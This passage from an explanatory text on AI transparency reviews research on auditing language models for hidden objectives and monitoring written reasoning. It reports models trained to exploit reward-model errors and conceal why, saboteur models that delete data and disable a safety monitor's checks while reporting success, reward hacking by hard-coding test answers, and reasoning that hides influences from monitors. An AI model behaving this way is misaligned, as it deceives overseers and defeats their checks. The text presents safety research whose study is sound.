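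*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how well this can work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own large model to produce most of about 800,000 training examples for smaller ones. One of the smaller models solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error. DeepSeek did not report results for a version trained on the answers alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

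OpenAI decided to hide the full reasoning of its o1 model and show users a model-written summary instead. Its reasons, given in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring is a reason to hide the reasoning because training it to be fit for customers may make it less useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

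In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

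The dispute gives American developers a reason to show less of their models' reasoning. Hiding it can't stop distillation, because paying customers still need the answers and competitors can train on those. It is unclear how much hiding the reasoning slows a competitor down.

Showing users a summary instead of the model's full reasoning can hide mistakes they would have caught. Suppose a tenant in Glasgow asks about an eviction notice, and the model assumes that English law applies. The full reasoning might include that assumption, which the tenant could then correct. A summary might mention only that the model had considered the relevant tenancy rules. Even if the original reasoning is faithful, the summary can leave out the part that matters, and an auditor with only public access can't compare the two.

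### Noise, query limits and privileged access

Developers can add noise to explanations, but random noise tends to cancel out if an attacker collects enough explanations. Noise can also leave intact the information an attacker needs. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the copied model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Ben Hmida and colleagues had more success against membership inference. They capped extreme attribution scores, deleted weak ones and added noise, or adjusted the explanation method's settings. They report that this cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect score, so the result doesn't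 show that the protected explanations still describe the model.

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee by adding noise during training. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and any set *S* of possible models, it requires

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Here *M* is the training procedure and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. Every explanation computed only from the finished model inherits the guarantee. With *ε* = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. Ben Hmida and colleagues used *ε* = 8 for their photographs, which allows a factor of almost 3,000 and still made the classifier about 10% worse. With a factor that large, the guarantee doesn't limit how many training records an attacker could correctly identify at a false accusation rate of 0.1%. In practice,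 leakage through most explanation types fell sharply, but for one type (rules stating which parts of an image are enough to determine the answer) it fell only from 45% to 42%. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the person receiving the explanation or keep the model secret.

Query limits help when copying a model takes millions of requests. They can't protect a lender if a single refusal letter reveals its whole decision rule. Oksuz and colleagues also note that a few requests for counterfactuals can look like ordinary use. Turning explanations off isn't a complete defence either, because attackers can estimate some of them from predictions alone.

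Giving different people different access is more promising. A refused applicant needs the data behind one decision and a few ways to change it. An auditor looking for bias needs the model and many people's results, and noise meant to stop copying would hinder the audit. The Court of Justice followed similar logic in CK's case by directing that disputed trade secrets go to an authority or a court. Some AI developers now give outside assessors access that the public doesn't have.

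This arrangement limits who can leak the model, but also who can find its faults. An auditor bound to secrecy may be unable to publish the evidence for a finding, and others would then have to trust the auditor's competence and independence. Proofpoint's administrators, the tenant in Glasgow and a refused borrower may each know something about their own case that no auditor would think to check.

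## Searching a language model for a hidden objective

An auditor who can read a language model's parameters, search its training data and question it at length may still struggle to tell why it behaves well. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people would approve of. A model that aims to be helpful and one that aims only to score well may therefore give the same answers in almost every test, and differ only when a bad answer would score well. If a model pursues a goal such as scoring well without disclosing it, researchers call that goal a hidden objective.

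Amodei argues for inspecting models' internals because a model's own answers are weak evidence when an auditor is looking for deceit. He compares relying on them to asking people whether they are terrorists. Barez and colleagues add that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but can't verify that it lacks one. In 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

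### A game with a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. In such a game, one group trains a model with a known fault, and other groups try to find the fault without knowing what it is.

The fault in this game concerned the reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such errors, including a tendency to give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette recipe. They trained the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described the errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The only thing these behaviours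 have in common is that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models.

At first the model readily admitted this when asked. The researchers therefore trained it never to give the reason for its odd behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three received a representative sample of the training data, and one received none. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with training data gave the right cause and identified the 52 errors, but the team without it failed.

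Questioning the model produced many clues. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained vaguely that this added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors began its answer in the style of private notes, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the winning teams made their breakthrough by finding the few training documents that described the errors. They could then read the list or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject.

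Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It is impossible to tell from one failure how much was due to missing data and how much to the team's skill. A real model's training data also may not contain a handful of documents that explain what is wrong with the model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best team found those documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. For each piece of text, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, *h*, which describes its activity. The autoencoder converts this into a longer list, *z*, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

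$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz$$

The weights *W*ᵢₙ and *b*ᵢₙ determine how strongly each component responds, and *σ* typically turns negative values into zero. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one component. To rebuild the activity, the autoencoder multiplies each direction by its entry in *z* and adds up the results. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = E_h\bigl[\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\bigr]$$

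The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *z*, weighted by *λ*.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity exactly by taking 3 of the first and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7*λ*, or by taking 5 of the third, for a penalty of 5*λ*. Training therefore favours the single component. If the model's activity points in that direction whenever a text is about chocolate, the third component will represent chocolate.

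Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every entry in *z* and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active components. The penalty also makes active components look weaker than they are. With *λ* = 1, the loss in the example is lowest when the third component has a value of 4.5 instead of 5. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest values and setting the rest to zero.

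People, or another AI model, label each of the autoencoder's components by reading the passages in which it is most active and inferring the concept. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can mislead an auditor. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of components may hardly ever activate. A specific component can also absorb part of a more general one. For example, a component for lying might stay inactive whenever a component for lying about test results is active, and an auditor who watched only the first would miss those lies. Even a sensible label doesn't prove that the language model uses the component to produce its answers.

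### What the autoencoder added

The winning researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and examined the components that became active. One of them responded most strongly to training documents about reward model errors. At first this looked like a way to extract information the model was concealing.

The researchers later found a simpler explanation. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the same documents equally well from the same sentence without using the audited model.

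The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor started from a particular odd behaviour. Searching the training data for text similar to the chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But the components active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward model errors as well as some for cooking. The researchers switched the components for reward model errors on and off, and showed that these caused the model to add chocolate. This tests whether the explanation is faithful, which a search of the training data can't do.

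The autoencoder in the game had also been prepared with the incriminating documents. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried a publicly available autoencoder on a copy of the experiment built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They found a component that was active when the model exploited several errors, for example by writing needless decimal points or recommending films. But on ordinary text, the component responded mainly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry terms. Nobody tested whether an auditor would have recognised what the component meant.

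In the original experiment, the model revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of attempts when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. Both rates fell to nearly zero on the copy after the researchers trained it to resist interrogation.

Anthropic also had AI agents play the original game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Autoencoders and semantic search were both key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

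### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

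The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method showed a model only good examples of evasive answers, while the stricter one also penalised confessions. They trained one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method, which made 56 models in total.

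The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, another AI model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results.

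| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The three prompting techniques made a difference only when another model used them on the agent's behalf. Without that help, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model it was examining would probably have written anyway.

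White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. The five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, white-box tools reduced success by three to four percentage points on average. No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and received the stricter training.

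One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. It used the autoencoder's components for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It succeeded in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion, which need no access to the model's internals.

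No white-box tool helped the agent with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages as users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder training.

The comparison may put white-box tools at some disadvantage. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a third tool read the model's activity only while it answered 50 general questions. A behaviour that depends on who the user is may leave little trace in those answers. The scaffolded tools, by contrast, could try new prompts and follow up on a hint from the agent.

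### Evidence that the auditor overlooks

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a component for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was directly related to the cheating. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

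Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. In half of their runs, the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty often produced confessions to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these confessions.

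In terms of the five steps, the tool's output showed evidence of the fault, but the auditor didn't recognise it. Human experts or a more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents may need less scaffolding as they improve. Still, the result is a reason to judge a tool by whether auditors reach the right conclusion with it. A developer who checked only whether the output contained relevant evidence would have rated some of these tools too highly.

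A gap of this kind also appeared in a test of Anthropic's own release procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. An automated agent tested these models and two benign ones in about 2,100 conversations each, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

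The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. In one conversation, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur removed the monitor's checks for signs of deception and self-preservation, and reported that the service was fixed.

The automated agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two models. Their average scores did not distinguish them from the benign models because those also misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

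This audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, and needed no sparse autoencoder. It worked even though one test had found blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of some models' responses. But a saboteur that made only plausible mistakes, or behaved well whenever it recognised a test, would be much harder to catch. The auditor said he would try hard to block a broad release of the saboteurs the audit identified. Withholding a model, like refusing to buy a backdoored one, protects users even if nobody can repair the model.

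### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers plant faults so that they have a known right answer to score an audit against. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a way to score explanations of behaviour that arises naturally. They reason that a good explanation should help someone predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt.

For example, the language model Gemma was asked to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' AI agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had caused the error, and anyone who understood this could have predicted the effect of changing them.

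The researchers collected many such cases, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. They gave a second AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, this predictor could use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result was the same with predictors from three different companies. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising how the predictor used each tool, but it found no improvement.

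The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the tool that writes in ordinary language explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Anthropic staff took part in this study and in AuditBench, and the company has invested heavily in interpretability, so neither study is likely to have been designed to make the tools look bad.

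Karvonen and colleagues think that planted faults are easier to find because they activate concepts that don't fit the context. For example, a model trained to keep a word secret may have the concept behind that word active when nothing in the conversation refers to it. An auditor can look for such concepts without understanding how the model works. In the code example, the cause was already in the prompt, so an auditor would expect to find it in the model's activity.

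A hidden objective that arose naturally could resemble either case. A model that came to pursue high scores might activate concepts related to scoring while writing a recipe, and an auditor would find that as suspicious as in Marks's game. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that natural faults may be spread more widely through a model than those planted by brief extra training. The prediction study also banned tools that change the model's activity, since using them could come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. It therefore didn't test the method that linked reward model errors to the chocolate omelette.

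The success rates on planted faults are therefore probably too optimistic for white-box tools. For black-box tools, they could be too high or too low. Many natural faults are easier to find by questioning because nobody has trained the model to conceal them, and Anthropic's automated testing found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4. But if a capable model deliberately concealed an objective, questioning could be less likely to expose it than with any model in AuditBench.

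As with the letters on the X-rays, an auditor who already suspects a cause can test it directly, in this case by editing the prompt. A full investigation of one behaviour in the prediction study cost about $1 to $2. Examining a model's internals matters more for questions that auditors can't clearly answer by editing the prompt, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider the tools' failure on checkable questions a bad sign for these harder ones.

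### What it means to find nothing

A developer using Amodei's brain scan to decide whether to release a model would need it to find faults, and would also want to know how far to trust a clean result.

Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden objective, and an audit raises no false alarms and detects a hidden objective 58% of the time, the rate for AuditBench's best tool. The audit would clear the 90 models without a hidden objective and about four with one, so a cleared model would still have a 4.5% chance of having one. If the detection rate were 22.2%, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, that chance would be 8%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. Real audits could do worse, because the AuditBench agent was told there was something to find and had ten guesses. The benchmark also can't be used to measure how often audits raise false alarms, because every model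 in it had a planted behaviour.

Inspecting a model's internals has the same problem. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis necessary for verifying that a capability is absent, but say that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. They imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 components most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and concludes that the model is safer. But components with harmless-looking labels could still contribute to deception. The autoencoder also only approximates the model, so it may miss a mechanism that the model contains.

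The survey therefore recommends that auditors state what share of the model they examined and with which tools. For instance, they could report that they found no mechanism for deception among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is much narrower than claiming that the model contains no such mechanism. Barez and colleagues want auditors to combine such findings with behavioural and adversarial tests.

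Even a detailed positive explanation may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on a type of abstract algebra. One group worked out the algorithm the networks used. A second group argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third then showed that both accounts had missed part of the algorithm. Commercial language models are far larger, and nobody knows in advance what they have learned.

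Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or black-box methods. Nanda still thought interpretability was worth investing in. Nanda originally wrote the essay to refute the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception, but later added a correction acknowledging that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

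The two therefore disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability can become. Nanda has since grown more pessimistic. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he thinks the field's most ambitious original goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably unachievable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods it can test on specific safety tasks. He pointed to work at Anthropic on models that recognise when they are being tested, where adjusting a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

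The evidence since Amodei's essay mostly supports Nanda's caution. The five to ten years of Amodei's bet have barely begun, but Anthropic's target date of 2027 for reliably detecting most model problems is close.

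## Reading a model's written reasoning

The researcher who identified Anthropic's saboteur models relied partly on the models' written reasoning. Developers now use a second AI model to check such reasoning on a much larger scale. One of the main faults they look for is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, one of which checks that a function returns 17 for a particular input. The agent can write a function that works, or one that returns 17 whenever it gets that input. Both earn the same reward, so training can reinforce either, and the developer can't tell from the score which one the agent wrote. A person could read the code, but agents write a lot of it, and a shortcut may look like ordinary programming. That person might, however,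 find the plan to take the shortcut in the agent's written reasoning.

### Why some reasoning has to be written

A language model's written reasoning becomes part of its input as it continues, so the text can affect what comes next. Deleting a heatmap or a SHAP score, by contrast, would not change the model's output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that on hard tasks the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation. This position paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and many other organisations.

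The argument rests on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers in order. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only if the model writes a token, which it then processes starting from the first layer.

A hypothetical network with three layers, each able to do one step of a calculation, would need at least three passes to solve a problem with nine steps that each depend on the one before. It would have to write down intermediate results between passes. Korbak and colleagues call this working memory. They add that people can usually understand what a model writes, because it learned from human text and tends to use words as people do. The model's design does not force it to use words this way.

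On easier tasks, models often write out reasoning when they don't need to. This reasoning can still expose misbehaviour, but a model could stop writing it without doing worse on the task. If misbehaviour would have been too complicated to carry out without writing, its absence from the written reasoning is therefore better evidence that it didn't happen. Even then, a model might decide to cheat without writing that down, and use the text only for the harmless-looking parts of the work. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

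The way models are trained is another reason to read their reasoning. If developers reward only the final answer, a model will lose points for admitting in the answer that it cheated, but not for admitting it in the reasoning.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI prompted a less capable language model to read coding agents' reasoning and flag reward hacking. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward often write this openly in their reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example. They cite Baker's study as evidence that a monitor with access to the reasoning can catch more than one that sees only actions. The monitor could also be weaker than the agent, which is encouraging because a developer will usually have no equally capable model to supervise its newest one.

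### Hints that models don't mention

A monitor can't flag what the reasoning leaves out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how much models leave out. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or a line of data containing the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention that influence.

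*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so reasoning that looked thorough was not a sign of honesty. When training taught models to use hints to earn rewards, a form of reward hacking, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of each model's changed answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage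 points apart.

A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Anyone who sees only the answer will miss most of these acknowledgments. This includes users when a developer hides the reasoning to keep it from competitors.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models would justify the same answer to a question and its reverse. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

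Many researchers nevertheless treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built written reasoning into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. For the medical papers, the estimate was 16 of 42. If a stray suggestion in a patient's notes led the model to its diagnosis, reading a tidy argument for that diagnosis gives a doctor much less protection than those papers imply.

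### Easy clues and hard clues

Anthropic's hints may have been too easy to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. A model can process "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in its written reasoning. The nonprofit evaluator METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), using 131 clues that ranged from trivial to hard.

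One of the harder clues was an email exchange about a brainteaser in which a donkey bites three inches off a piece of pasta and leaves eight, and the reader has to add 4 to the original length (8 + 3 + 4 = 15). METR measured how often each model could solve a clue without written reasoning, and classified the clue as requiring written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The clues METR had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

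METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed on all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. If a model got a problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out. This standard is looser than Anthropic's. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then wonder what 16 plus 7 is. That gives a false source for the numbers but still shows the steps. By the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

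METR then had OpenAI's o3 model guess whether a model had used a clue. o3 saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for clues the models could solve without writing out their reasoning, it detected 99% of uses on average. Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal that a model used a clue, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks odd without a derivation.

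These figures come from favourable conditions. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The experiment also uses copying an answer as a stand-in for sabotage or deception, which may leave less obvious gaps in the reasoning. But it explains why the same kind of text can look so unreliable in Anthropic's test and so informative in METR's.

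### What an alarm is worth

The usefulness of a monitor that catches 99.3% of hacks depends heavily on how common hacking is. Suppose a developer uses a monitor with METR's two rates on 10,000 tasks.

| Share of tasks hacked | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 993 of 1,000 | 342 | 74% |
| 1% | 99 of 100 | 376 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 380 | 3% |

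At a hacking rate of 1%, the monitor misses about one hack, but nearly four out of five alarms are false. Raising the 99.3% detection rate would hardly help a developer who needs fewer false alarms. The share of honest runs the monitor clears matters much more. On the examples METR used to develop its detector, the detector cleared 99.95% of honest runs, which would mean about five false alarms instead of 376. On new examples it cleared 96.2%, which multiplies the false alarms by about 75.

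Whether 376 false alarms are too many depends on how much work each one causes. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if responding takes little effort, such as having the model try the task again. If every alarm goes to an engineer, a developer running a million tasks a day would have about 38,000 false alarms to check daily, and the engineers would soon stop reading them carefully.

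### When the reader misjudges the text

Catching a fault also requires a monitor that can interpret the reasoning correctly. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about the code's security, that model's answer and even the reference answer. The jury had to rate the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

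The jury gave the right rating 42% of the time for one of the three models it assessed, while rating every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. It recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses across all three models. In one case it accepted a claim that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program write past its allotted memory. Two human reviewers rejected the claim, and the overflow couldn't happen that way because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

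The jury's failure shows that the third of the five steps can fail even when all the relevant information is available. Monitors for reward hacking may fail less often, because judging a technical argument is harder than noticing a plan to cheat.

A monitor's success can also be misleading. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues' monitor correctly identified when an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the experiment didn't show that the reasoning had helped. A fair test has to compare monitors with and without access to the reasoning.

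### Keeping the reasoning informative

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because ordinary development decisions could destroy it. A developer might penalise long reasoning to save money, reward reasoning that looks good, or adopt a design that can do more reasoning without writing it down. Heavy training on final answers alone could also make the written reasoning drift from readable English. The position paper therefore recommends that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

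Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide a fault instead of removing it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore use no monitor in their training. They reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\Bigl[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

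The model makes *n* attempts at the same prompt *x*. In attempt *i* it writes reasoning *z*ᵢ and then an output *o*ᵢ of |*o*ᵢ| tokens, and *π* is the probability the model gives to an output. Suppose there are four attempts and the output is a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the token is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero because the reasoning doesn't help a reader predict the output.

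A model could try to earn this reward by inventing a private code. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

They first trained a model to reason more briefly, which lowered an AI judge's rating of its reasoning on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Applying the method then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. They also tried the method on a small coding model whose reasoning concealed its hacks. It raised a monitor's detection rate from 1.4% to 37.4%, which still left more than 60% of the hacks undetected, and raised the false alarm rate only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

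### Monitoring in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use a second model as a monitor. Once Astra has finished a task, the monitor gets a question about Astra's behaviour. The monitor might have to tell whether a hint influenced Astra's answer, which method Astra used, or whether Astra hacked its reward. The monitor sees Astra's reasoning, its actions or both.

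OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which is essentially the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. METR's detector would score about 0.96 (0.993 × 0.962). A coin toss would score 0.25, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Astra scored below Sol at most lengths, mainly because it wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed but did not always close when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion, much as in Anthropic's hint test. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal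 code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the gain was real, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. But in one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding them.

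The UK AI Security Institute tested how much mathematics Astra could do without writing, and OpenAI published the results in the same document. Astra solved competition problems with a length of 30.9 minutes half the time, while for Sol the equivalent length was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If the increase is even roughly right, the working-memory argument applies to fewer tasks than it did a year ago, because a misbehaving model could do much more before it had to write anything down.

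The model's design may be one reason. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites media reports that Astra uses a "looped" Transformer, which can reason for longer without writing. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Other developers report similar difficulties. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. The three companies use different tests, so their results don't show whose models are easiest to monitor.

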